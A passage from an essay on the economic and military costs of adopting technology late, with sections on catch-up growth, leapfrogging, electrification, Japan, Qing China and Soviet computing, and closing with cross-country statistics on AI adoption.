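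The possible saving from nuclear power was also limited. Americans spend a little under 2 per cent of national output on electricity, and generation accounts for perhaps 60 per cent of that. Even if nuclear power had halved the cost of all generation, the direct saving would be about half a per cent of output a year. Cheap power could have raised the gain by attracting new industries, though France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors and has not grown noticeably faster than its neighbours. The harm to health from burning coal is a stronger argument against the delay than lost income.

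### Which delays people remember

People mostly remember delays to technologies that later succeeded. Hausman studied mobile phones and voice mail, which were both very popular by the 1990s. His paper also mentions AT&T's Picturephone, a video telephone that failed commercially. If the FCC had delayed the Picturephone for ten years, consumers would have lost almost nothing, and economists would have had no reason to estimate the cost. Averaging the famous cases therefore overstates the cost of a typical delay.

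Delays that prevented harm are also easy to leave out. In 1960 the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, until it had better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American. Most estimates of the cost of delay subtract no comparable benefit, either because there was none or because nobody looked for it.

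There is also a bias in the other direction. If a restriction stops a technology completely, nobody finds out what it would have been worth, so the most expensive delays could be invisible. Forecasts are little help, because a government deciding whether to wait cannot tell whether they are too high or too low. AT&T expected about a million mobile subscribers by 1999, and there turned out to be more than 40 times as many. A consultancy's analysis for the Australian government in 2007 assumed that GM canola would cover 80 per cent of canola land within eight years, about four times what farmers planted.

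We have the least evidence on general purpose technologies. Of the cases above, only computers and electricity are clearly general purpose, and both were only partly restricted. Brazil kept its mainframes and tolerated a large black market, and Britain's electricity companies kept operating under less attractive terms. Japan during its seclusion and Qing China, which resisted railways, refused more broadly, but they differed from the leading countries in many other ways, so the effect of refusing is hard to isolate. No modern rich country has shut out a general purpose technology during the years when it was adding most to growth elsewhere, so we can't infer the cost of doing so from the small losses in the table.

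## Can late countries catch up?

Late countries can catch up, but only a minority have done so completely. Japan took about a century to overtake the average rich country, while South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore closed much of the gap in 35 years. Most of Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa is still far behind, although new technologies now reach both regions much sooner than they used to.

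### The advantages of starting late

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made the classic case that lateness can help in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). He argued that late countries industrialise differently from the pioneers, and often faster. They can import machines that took others decades to develop, and can build large modern plants from the start. But they need substitutes for things the pioneers already had. British factory owners could rely on their own profits for capital, whereas Germany used large banks and Russia, which was further behind, used taxes and state orders. Russian industry grew by about 8 per cent a year in the 1890s. Gerschenkron also thought that the most backward countries relied most on coercion.

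*Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) builds this advantage into a growth model. A country far behind the frontier has a lot to copy, so it can improve quickly. As it gets closer, there is less left to copy and its growth slows. In this model, a country that always adopts late grows exactly as fast as the frontier in the long run, but at a lower level of income.

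A simpler model, published by Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps in 1966, shows what determines the size of the loss. Suppose a country closes a fraction s of its technology gap each year, while the frontier advances at a rate g. Its technology then settles at this level:

long-run level (as a share of the frontier) = s ÷ (s + g)

If the country falls below that level, it makes up a fraction s + g of the shortfall each year. The table assumes the frontier advances by 2 per cent a year.

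| Share of the gap closed each year | Long-run level, relative to the frontier | Years to recover half of a setback |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 17 |
| 4% | 67% | 12 |
| 8% | 80% | 7 |

Countries that are good at absorbing technology end up closer to the frontier and recover faster. If the frontier advanced by 10 per cent a year, the country in the last row would settle at 44 per cent of the frontier level instead of 80 per cent.

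### Leapfrogging

A late country sometimes overtakes the leader, which economists call *leapfrogging*. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) explains how the leader's success can cause this. In its model, workers become more productive as their country gains experience with a technology. When a better technology appears, nobody has experience with it, so at first it may be less productive than the old one.

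Suppose a worker can make 100 units a day with the old technology and 80 with the new one, so firms in the leading country keep the old one. Wages in the late country are a third lower, which is the gap the model gives if people spend 60 per cent of their income on manufactured goods. Firms there adopt the new technology because a unit made with it costs them 17 per cent less than the leader's. As they gain experience, they eventually overtake the leader. The leader's firms might not switch even if they foresaw this, because each firm learns from the whole country's experience and would lose money by going first.

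In the model, leapfrogging requires four conditions. Wages must be much higher in the leading country, the new technology must look unproductive to experienced firms, experience with the old technology must be of little use with the new one, and the new one must eventually be much better. A rich country that deliberately waits does not meet the first condition, since its wages are already high. It might avoid some of the pioneers' mistakes, but it would not gain the cost advantage that drives leapfrogging.

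Brezis and her co-authors give the Netherlands as an example. The Dutch were rich from shipping, banking and trade, and had little reason to take up cotton spinning in the eighteenth century. Their income per person was about 50 per cent above Britain's in 1700 and 12 per cent below it in 1820. But by 1979 they were richer than the British again, by about 10 per cent. The paper also suggested that Japan might be overtaking the United States, which did not happen.

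American mills provide more detailed evidence that old equipment can hold back its owners. Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Gaining Steam*, found that most of the shift from water to steam came from new mills, while existing mills rarely changed. Better steam engines also brought faster growth to counties with less water power. However, many small new mills still opened with water wheels and then became locked in to water power, so starting late did not guarantee that a mill would use steam.

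Mobile phones are the best-known modern example of leapfrogging, because many poor countries adopted them without first building a full landline network. Fink and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for income, 4G coverage is 35 per cent higher in developing economies than in advanced ones, 2G coverage is 10 per cent higher and 3G coverage is 2 per cent lower. The 4G estimate is based on only 32 countries, and none of these figures measures use. For mobile phones themselves, the same study uses older data and puts developing economies at 43 per cent of the advanced level. Poor countries have clearly skipped a generation of equipment, but the study does not show that they use the new generation more intensively than advanced economies do.

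### Electric motors and the wait for gains

A late country may also be able to skip part of the wait between adopting a technology and benefiting from it. The economic historian Paul David made this wait famous in 1990 by comparing computers with electric motors. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work, reports that in 1900, about two decades after the light bulb, motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), the full change from shafts and belts to motors on individual machines lasted from 1880 until 1930.

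The delay was mostly rational. Factory owners had buildings and steam engines that still worked, and replacing them early would have lost the owners money. The big savings came only with new plants. Once each machine had its own motor, factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so owners could build light single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of production. They could also change one department without stopping the others.

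*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) shows that the gains from electricity came late in American manufacturing. Total factor productivity there grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Electricity was one cause of this surge. Another was the end of mass immigration from Europe, which had raised wages sharply and so pushed firms to hire more carefully and organise work better.

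David and Wright argue that later countries could copy the finished design without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories relied on electric power about as much as American ones. Japan used steam for an unusually short time because its factories moved to electricity so soon after they mechanised.

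The figures for electricity use per worker are less encouraging. *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2002) estimates that Britain, Germany and Japan were 10 to 15 years behind the United States in factory electrification in the mid-1920s. British and German factories used as much electricity per worker in 1925 as American factories had in 1912. By 1938 they had reached only the American level of the early 1920s, so on this measure the lag had not shrunk. British factories had switched to electric power, but they still used much less of it per worker than American factories did.

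The gains were late as well. Ristuccia and Solomou date the American acceleration in output per worker to about 1906–24, whereas most of the British and Japanese acceleration came in the 1930s. Germany grew quickly after 1925 but did not return to its pre-war trend. Britain had used electric light since 1878, so it waited longer than the United States between first use and large gains in manufacturing. Japan is a better example of a country that shortened the wait.

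### Japan and East Asia

Japan is the strongest example of a country catching up from far behind. It began to industrialise in earnest after the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when a new government set out to modernise the country. Comin and Hobijn compare Japan's income per person with the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

| Year | Japan's income per person, relative to the OECD average |
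|---|---|
| 1870 | 42% |
| 1920 | 56% |
| 1980 | 126% |

Japan's adoption lags shrank over the same period. It got steamships about as late as Latin America did, although its wartime shipping losses make that estimate doubtful. Its lags were similar to those of OECD countries for other nineteenth-century inventions and shorter for twentieth-century ones. It adopted the oxygen furnace for making steel five years earlier than the OECD countries did.

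Income took much longer to catch up than technology. In 1920 Japan was using most of the same inventions as the rich countries, yet its income was still 44 per cent below theirs. Japan's income also caught up less smoothly than the table suggests. Brezis and her co-authors reproduce figures showing that it was 33 per cent of the American level in 1870, only 18 per cent in 1950, after the war, and 73 per cent in 1979. Most of Japan's catch-up with the United States therefore happened between 1950 and 1979.

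Income per person in South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore grew even faster and for longer, by about 6 per cent a year between 1960 and 1995. A country growing at that rate from a fifth of the leaders' income in 1960 would have reached about three quarters of it by 1995, if the leaders grew by 2 per cent a year. These four economies often took longer than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but they adopted later ones about as quickly as OECD countries.

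Economists disagree about how much of this growth came from better technology. Alwyn Young attributed most of it to extra investment and labour, and estimated that total factor productivity in Singapore fell by 0.7 per cent a year. Chang-Tai Hsieh estimated that it rose by 2.2 per cent a year. Part of the dispute is about how to count new machines, since a country that buys a better machine is both investing and adopting technology. All four economies had shorter lags during the boom, but that does not show how much of the boom the shorter lags caused.

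### Why leaders often stay ahead

The leapfrogging model also explains why most late countries do not overtake anyone. Between major breakthroughs, the country that makes the most manufactured goods gains the most experience, so its productivity lead keeps growing. AI that helps to build its own successors could strengthen this effect. In the model, however, the wage gap stays the same, because manufactured goods become cheaper and people in the late country buy them too. So even a country locked out of the leading industry has a lower income but does not grow more slowly.

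The model assumes that experience stays within a country. Skilled people learn from their neighbours, and much of what they know is hard to write down. Firms therefore cluster where their suppliers, rivals and potential employees already are, and a country without such a cluster must attract all of them at once. This is a serious obstacle for a country that wants to produce a technology, but a smaller one if it only wants to use it.

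Early producers can also set technical standards in their favour. European firms such as Nokia and Ericsson helped design the main standard for 2G phones, and later manufacturers had to pay for their patents. China promoted its own standard for 3G and did not license any 3G networks until 2009, eight years after the first service opened in Japan. Yet by 5G, Chinese firms owned many of the patents essential to the standard. A new generation of technology gives late producers another chance to influence the standard, while users can benefit from a settled standard straight away.

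Some technological leads seem to have lasted for centuries. Comin, William Easterly and Erik Gong (2010) scored different parts of the world from 0 to 1 on the technologies people used there in 1000 BC, AD 0 and AD 1500. Comin and Mestieri report that the average score in 1500 was 0.87 in Europe, 0.66 in Asia, 0.32 in Africa and 0.14 in the Americas. Places with high scores in one period tended to have high scores in the next, and the scores for 1500 help predict income today. The link is stronger when the researchers use the scores of the places where people's ancestors lived, since most Americans' ancestors lived elsewhere in 1500.

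In *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, Comin attributes this persistence to knowledge. Firms usually find uses for a new technology through their experience with an older one, and countries that led in a field around 1500 later founded schools to teach it. He therefore considers leapfrogging rare. But these are broad correlations over 500 years. They leave room for large exceptions, such as Japan, and are weak evidence about a rich country that falls five years behind.

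Countries can also fall behind, as Latin America has. Argentina and Chile were among the richest countries in the world around 1900, and the region adopted technologies invented before 1950 faster than the average country, but it has adopted later ones more slowly. In sub-Saharan Africa, the extra adoption lag fell from 30 years for the telegraph to one or two years for the most recent technologies in Comin and Hobijn's data, but incomes did not catch up.

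### What successful countries had in common

Researchers usually credit successful catch-up to open trade, engineering skills, finance and capable government. Acemoglu and his co-authors list similar conditions, including education, good management and access to credit. Their evidence is mainly correlations between countries and between firms, which cannot show, for example, whether good schools made countries rich or whether countries built good schools after they became rich.

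The best evidence concerns engineering skills. In the late nineteenth century, most technical manuals were in a few European languages. Japan's Meiji government paid for translations and dictionaries on a huge scale. Réka Juhász, Shogo Sakabe and David Weinstein found in a 2024 paper that Japan's industries began to benefit from Western inventions only after the country had about as many technical books as Germany had in 1870. Countries without such books did not see the same shift. The result also suggests that capable government helps countries catch up, because private publishers had not produced the translations and dictionaries themselves.

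General schooling also matters. David and Wright think electrification raised American productivity more than British productivity partly because many more Americans had been to high school. The new factories needed workers who could read instructions and learn new routines. In Britain, apprenticeships were declining and little had replaced them.

The evidence on trade is mixed. All four East Asian economies exported heavily, but South Korea and Taiwan also protected their home markets. Many Latin American countries protected their industries too, as Brazil did with computers, but put less pressure on them to export. Access to foreign machines and customers may therefore matter more than free trade. The evidence on finance comes mostly from national histories like Gerschenkron's, in which banks and governments did many other things at the same time, so the effect of finance is hard to isolate.

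Choosing cases after the fact can also mislead. In 1986 the economist William Baumol studied 16 countries and found that those that had been poorest in 1870 later grew fastest. But all 16 had become rich by the time he chose them. Two years later J. Bradford De Long instead chose countries that had looked promising in 1870, which added Argentina, Chile and Portugal and removed Japan, and the pattern mostly disappeared. Any list of what made Japan and South Korea succeed has the same weakness, and a few successes cannot show which conditions were essential.

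### The cost of slow catch-up

A country that eventually catches up still loses the income it would have had in the meantime. If Japan's income moved smoothly between the three dates in the table, it reached the OECD average in the early 1960s, and the yearly shortfalls since 1870 add up to about 36 years of average OECD income per person. Adopting technology late caused only part of this loss, since Japan was also poor for other reasons.

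The speed of recovery matters as much as the size of the initial loss. If a country starts 10 per cent below its normal income and makes up a constant fraction of the shortfall each year, its total loss is:

total loss = 10% ÷ fraction made up each year

A country that makes up 10 per cent of the shortfall each year loses one year's output in total, and one that makes up 4 per cent loses two and a half years' output. In 1991 Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin estimated that poorer American states closed about 2 per cent of their income gap each year. At that rate a country would lose five years' output in total, and half of the shortfall would remain after 35 years.

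Rich countries that fall a few years behind already have most of the schools, banks and engineers that Japan had to build up, so British manufacturing between the wars is a closer comparison for them. Ristuccia and Solomou find that British factories' output per worker fell from about 50 per cent of the American level before 1913 to 40 per cent in 1922, then returned to about 50 per cent in the 1930s. The First World War caused part of the fall. The recovery took 10 to 15 years, and part of it happened because American productivity fell during the Depression.

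## Does late adoption cost a country its power?

Late adoption can weaken a country even when it barely reduces its income, because a rival that is ahead for a few years can win a war in that time. Most of the clear examples of this involve a particular weapon. Countries that fell behind in a general purpose technology usually lost power over decades, and weak state finances, bad institutions and civil war caused much of that loss.

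If a country's output falls 5 per cent below an equal rival's for ten years and then recovers, the country loses half a year's output, which few people would notice a generation later. But if the rival used those ten years to build weapons the late country could not match, it might seize territory and never give it back. Lost income is therefore an incomplete measure of the harm from late adoption when states fear each other.

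### Two theories of technology and power

The traditional explanation of how technology shifts power is the *leading-sector theory*. Each technological revolution creates a few new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles or chemicals. The country that dominates one of them early earns monopoly profits, grows faster than its rivals and becomes the leading power. To dominate an industry, it needs brilliant inventors and top research centres, and it must stop its discoveries from leaking abroad.

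The political scientist Jeffrey Ding proposed a rival theory in his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), and expanded it into a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In his *diffusion theory*, the winner is the country that spreads a general purpose technology through its whole economy. This takes decades, and the gains come from many industries. Ordinary engineers matter more than famous inventors, because thousands of firms need someone who can make the technology work for them.

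Ding's theory covers only how technology slowly increases a country's power by raising its productivity. In a podcast interview, ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers* (2025), he says he studies productivity because countries have historically gained economic leadership first and turned it into military strength later. The theory does not cover a sudden military gap between two equally productive countries.

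If the leading-sector theory is right, slowing AI development is the bigger risk, because another country could take over the AI industry. If Ding is right, slowing deployment would do more harm, because it would delay the use of AI across the economy no matter who built the models.

### Ding's three cases

Ding tests the theories on three periods in which one country overtook another or seemed about to.

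| Period | Leading-sector prediction | Diffusion prediction | What Ding finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First industrial revolution, about 1780–1840 | Britain rises quickly by dominating cotton | Britain rises slowly as many industries take up machinery | Growth sped up decades after the main inventions |
| Second industrial revolution, 1870–1914 | Germany gains most, through chemicals | The country that spreads machine tools most widely gains most | The United States took the lead |
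| Information technology, about 1960–2000 | Japan overtakes the United States through electronics | Japan stalls unless its other industries adopt computers | Japan stalled |

Both theories predict Britain's rise, so the test is when and how it happened. According to a review of the book, Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* (2024), British productivity and industrial output began to rise dramatically only decades after the spinning jenny and the water frame. In an earlier interview, Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), Ding says that a new process made wrought iron cheap in the late 1700s, but that its main effect on growth came after about 1815, once engineers could build precise iron machinery for other industries. Iron goods were never a large share of British exports.

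France also produced many of the major inventions, and the Netherlands already had cheap coal when iron machinery began to spread. Ding therefore credits Britain's large number of competent mechanics, some of whom learned at evening lectures. The slow start fits Crafts's finding that steam added little to British growth before 1830. But cotton made up about half of British exports by the 1830s, so dominating a leading sector may also have helped.

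In the second case, Germany led the world in chemistry, and the best American students went there for their doctorates. European firms also built very sophisticated machine tools, but American firms used machine tools in far more industries, to make standard parts that fitted any copy of a product. Ding attributes this wider use to training. The Morrill Act of 1862 funded American colleges that taught the "mechanical arts", while Britain trained too few mechanical engineers and Germany taught its engineers theory with little connection to industry.

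Machine tools may not explain why America overtook Britain, though. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry found in 1998 that American factory workers already produced about twice as much as British ones in 1870, and that the ratio changed little before 1914. The American economy as a whole overtook Britain's mainly because workers left farming and services became more productive.

Japan is Ding's most useful case, because the leading-sector theory predicted that it would overtake the United States, and it never did. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry in the 1980s. In another interview, EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding says that Japanese productivity rose from about 30 per cent of the American level to within 5 per cent of it at one point. Japan then fell back as American firms, especially in services,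 made better use of computers. American universities had expanded their computer science courses as they saw fit, while Japan's education ministry tried to control the software curriculum.

Japan also suffered a crash in share and property prices in the early 1990s. Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott argued in 2002 that slow growth in total factor productivity, rather than a shortage of credit, explains most of the lost decade that followed. This is consistent with Ding's account, but slow productivity growth can have other causes. Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap showed in 2008 that Japanese banks kept failing firms alive, which held back healthier competitors. Western Europe had no comparable banking crisis in the late 1990s, yet it still fell behind the United States in services that used computers. Ding's explanation therefore probably accounts for at least part of Japan's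 stagnation.

### Objections to the diffusion theory

Three cases are very few, and Ding knew how each one ended when he chose which technologies to emphasise. He counts electricity as a general purpose technology, but American factories got most of their gains from it after 1915, too late to explain why the United States overtook Britain. Machine tools fit the dates better. The book also compares computer use across a larger group of countries, but that comparison tests whether software skills help computers spread, not whether their spread makes a country powerful.

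In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory explains the past but cannot guide policy unless governments can recognise a general purpose technology in advance. Ding replies that patents give early clues. For example, patents that cite machine learning come from a wider range of fields than patents that cite biotechnology. This shows that many inventors are interested in AI, but not that AI will raise productivity.

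David Kang, another reviewer, doubts that Japan could ever have overtaken the United States, because its population was much smaller. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the income per person. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, since a large, poor country must spend much of its output on welfare and domestic security. He adds that Japan's economy reached 71 per cent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now about 65 per cent.

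The 71 per cent figure overstates the relative size of Japan's economy because the yen was very strong. Japan had about half the American population and, by Ding's own figure, at most 85 per cent of American income per person. Its economy was therefore only about 40 per cent as large as America's at comparable prices, which supports Kang's doubts about Japan.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out in the same reviews that the countries that spread a technology best do not always become great powers. Canada and Norway used far more electricity per person than Britain in the 1930s but were not more powerful. Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might spread unusually fast, because it replaces workers and can reproduce itself.

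Ding expects AI to spread slowly. He dates the current form of AI to 2012, when the program AlexNet beat older methods at recognising images. In 2022 he said AI might take four decades to affect national productivity, and in 2025 he told ECIPE he expected no huge effect before 2030, even in the country that adopted it first. When asked in 2024 about AI that improves itself, he said people would still have to monitor the systems and reorganise work around them.

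AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so the technology may keep improving much faster than electric motors did. Ding's point about reorganising work is harder to dismiss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of work only by 2116. A year earlier, the date for full automation had been 2164, so these forecasts are unstable. But unlike an electric motor, an AI system can help a factory owner plan a new factory.

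### Qing China

Opponents of slowing AI often cite nineteenth-century China. An article from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, argues that China resisted railways and factories for fear of social upheaval and, within decades, lost territory to stronger powers. The Chinese authorities did resist railways. In 1877 they bought and tore up a short line near Shanghai that foreign merchants had opened without permission the year before. When war with Japan began in 1894, China had a few hundred kilometres of track, while Japan, a far smaller country, had more than 3,000.

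China's first major defeat came too early for railways to explain it. Britain won the First Opium War in 1842, only 12 years after its first intercity railway opened. British steamers could carry guns up Chinese rivers against the wind and current, and British guns were better, so technology decided many of the battles. But the gap was more in ships and weapons than in how the two economies used steam. China was also already much poorer. Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li estimated in 2018 that Chinese income per person was less than a third of Britain's by 1800, before any country had a public steam railway.

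The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war from 1850 to 1864, then did more harm than any foreign army. It killed perhaps 20 million people and ruined some of China's richest provinces. Britain and France invaded again during the rebellion. To defeat the rebels, the court let provincial leaders raise their own armies and taxes, which permanently weakened its control.

The Qing state was also short of money. By most estimates it collected a few per cent of national income in taxes, compared with roughly a tenth in Britain. By the 1890s Japan's government raised about as much revenue as China's central government, though Japan had a tenth of the population. China could not have paid for a large railway network without borrowing abroad, which many officials opposed.

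The war of 1894–95 is the best test, because China had been buying modern weapons for 30 years. Its two German-built battleships were bigger and better protected than any Japanese ship at the Battle of the Yalu in September 1894, but the Japanese fleet was faster and had more quick-firing guns. The Chinese fleet was short of good shells and had bought no major warships since the late 1880s, and China's other regional fleets mostly stayed out of the war. A shortage of money and divided command explain much of the defeat. Late industrialisation also contributed, since railways would have brought troops to the front sooner and better factories could have supplied more ammunition.

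Defeat in 1895 made the shortage of money worse, because the peace treaty required China to pay Japan more than twice the central government's yearly revenue. China still built over 9,000 km of railway by 1911, mostly with foreign money. But the government's plan to take over private railway projects then set off a revolt, and the dynasty fell within months. Late technology was probably a main cause of the defeat in 1842, a contributing cause in 1895 and only a minor cause of the final collapse.

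### Soviet computing

The Soviet Union built computers early but was slow to use them widely. By 1951, engineers in Kyiv were running one of the first modern computers in continental Europe. In the late 1960s the government decided to copy an IBM design, and the first copies appeared around 1972, about seven years after IBM began delivering the original. By the late 1980s Soviet citizens and organisations had at most a few hundred thousand personal computers, while Americans had tens of millions.

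Ding shows in a short essay, *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), that other Soviet technologies followed the same pattern. By 1970 the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its output on research than any other country. One comparison of countries across nine areas of technology ranked it first at pioneering inventions and last at spreading them through the economy. Western governments overestimated Soviet strength because they counted scientists and breakthroughs. Ding thinks they are repeating the mistake with China, which ranked 67 places below the United States on an international index of digital technology access and use.

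The planned economy was the main reason the Soviet Union was slow to adopt computers. Soviet managers earned bonuses for meeting production targets, so they had little reason to stop a production line to install new technology. In 1970 the leadership shelved a plan by the mathematician Viktor Glushkov for a national computer network, partly because ministries did not want to give up control of their information. The same institutions wasted labour and materials throughout the economy, so the Soviet Union would have declined even with better computers.

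By a rough calculation, late adoption of computers can explain only a little of the Soviet Union's decline. On Crafts's figures, computers and communications equipment raised American output by about 12 per cent between 1974 and 1990. Even if the Soviet Union had gained nothing from them, matching that gain would have made its economy only about 12 per cent larger, when Soviet income per person in 1990 was roughly a third of the American level. Much of the slowdown in Soviet growth had already happened by the mid-1970s, and the big American computer boom began after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Heavy military spending, the fall in oil prices in 1986, failed reforms and national independence movements each did more than late computing to bring the country down.

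The military effect may have been larger. In the early 1980s Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, warned that computers were making conventional weapons far more accurate and that the country had to keep up. Such worries strengthened the case for the reforms that the government later lost control of. In 1991 an American-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's largely Soviet-equipped army and lost very few soldiers. Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that technology alone could not explain the result, because the Iraqis also made basic mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. The Soviet Union itself never faced such an attack, and its nuclear weapons made one very unlikely.

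### When a short lag has been decisive

The political scientist Michael Horowitz has studied how military innovations spread. According to *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of his book, a country can adopt one only if it has enough money and its armed forces can change how they recruit, train and operate. Rich rivals soon copy an innovation that only costs money, but the leader can stay ahead for much longer if the innovation also requires a new kind of organisation.

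Britain's HMS *Dreadnought* made every existing battleship obsolete in 1906, but Germany had ships of the same type in service by 1909. The new design also hurt Britain by devaluing the large fleet of older battleships that had kept it ahead. Aircraft carriers were harder to copy because navies had to train pilots, promote a new kind of officer and learn to fight at long range. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1941 Japan and the United States were using carriers better.

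Horowitz's theory fits some innovations better than others. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, critics reported that after they corrected problems in the research design, his statistics on suicide terrorism no longer supported the theory. They accepted that organisation matters for military innovations in general, and had already found that it slowed the spread of drones.

Adopting a technology late has had permanent consequences when war came before the country caught up. When Prussia fought Austria in 1866, its soldiers had rifles that loaded from the back, so they could fire several times faster than the Austrians and reload lying down. Prussia also had better railway links to the front. It won in seven weeks. Austria had known about the rifle for years and began converting its own rifles soon after the war, but it never regained its influence in Germany.

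Four years later the French had the better rifle, with about twice the range of the Prussian one, but they lost to Prussia, which had better artillery, mobilised faster and had more capable commanders. A lead in one technology was therefore decisive only when the other side could not make up for it in other ways.

The United States had an extreme technological lead from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. It used them against Japan three weeks after the first test, though Japan was already losing. The monopoly achieved much less against the Soviet Union, which tightened its control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin during those years. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and its leaders did not want another world war.

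AI is harder to classify because it is not a single weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) compares it to electricity and the combustion engine. He expects AI developed for commercial use to spread quickly between armed forces, which would make early leads hard to keep. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he adds that using AI well in war could require a lot of organisational change. A country could then obtain a rival's technology within months but take years to use it as effectively.

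Others expect a short lead in AI to be decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that whoever leads on *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, will have a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over a rival with nuclear weapons. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* also warns that very short leads could have lasting consequences, although it describes the race as having no clear end. But without a clear end, a late country can still catch up unless the leader does something irreversible first.

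Horowitz wrote in 2018 about AI built for narrow tasks, so his argument does not rule out Aschenbrenner's. A lead of a few months would matter far more if AI could produce years of military research in that time. But the leading country would still have to build the new weapons, train people to use them and be willing to attack a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 ended before the United States was both able and willing to exploit it fully.

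## How much would a lag in AI cost?

On most economists' forecasts, a country that adopts AI one to five years late would be between 0.1 and about 7 per cent poorer when the gap is widest. Forecasters who expect AI to replace nearly all human work predict far larger losses, and in some of their models the gap keeps widening. The size of the loss depends much more on AI's effect on growth than on the length of the delay, because forecasts of that effect differ about 200-fold.

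### How unevenly countries use AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, during a given period. The table's first two columns come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The third comes from *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), an article about the next edition in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The "Global North" is roughly the rich countries, and the "Global South" is the rest.

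| Country or region | Second half of 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Germany | 28.6% | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Global North | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
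| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reports that AI use is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Nearly four billion people still lack the electricity, internet connection or computing they would need to use AI, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*.

The United States builds most of the leading models, but Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) ranked it 24th in AI use. Building the technology and using it were separate achievements with electricity too.

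Measured in time, the gaps among rich countries look small. Germany's latest figure falls between the American figures for the first and second quarters of 2026, so Germany was a little over a month behind. The Global South has still not reached the 22.9 per cent that the Global North had reached in the first half of 2025, so it is more than a year behind. Over the following year, the gap between them grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, but the ratio of the North's rate to the South's hardly changed, rising from 1.75 to 1.78.

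South Korea shows how quickly a country can move up. Its AI adoption rate rose from about 26 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 per cent a year later. Microsoft attributes part of the rise to GPT-5, an OpenAI model much better at Korean than earlier ones. Koreans got the improvement as soon as OpenAI released it, without buying or installing anything.

Microsoft derives these figures from data on its own products, adjusting for differences in devices and internet access. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. This is a serious weakness because China is the country American politicians most fear losing to.

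The figures also count someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory et al., 2025) measured how much each country used Anthropic's model Claude relative to its working-age population. Singapore's use was 4.6 times the amount expected for its population, India's 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. On average, a working-age Singaporean therefore used Claude about 23 times as much as a working-age Nigerian. Claude is only one product, and its popularity varies between countries for other reasons, but the result suggests that countries differ more in how much they use AI than in how many people have tried it.

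### AI and earlier technologies at the same age

Americans have taken up AI at work much faster than they took up personal computers. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) count the years from each technology's first usable product. For generative AI, they choose GPT-2, an OpenAI language model released in February 2019.

| Technology | First usable product | Share of American workers using it at work | Years since first product |
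|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1977 | 46% (1993) | 16 |
| Internet | 1995 | 42% (2001) | 6 |
| Generative AI | 2019 | 45% (2026) | 7 |

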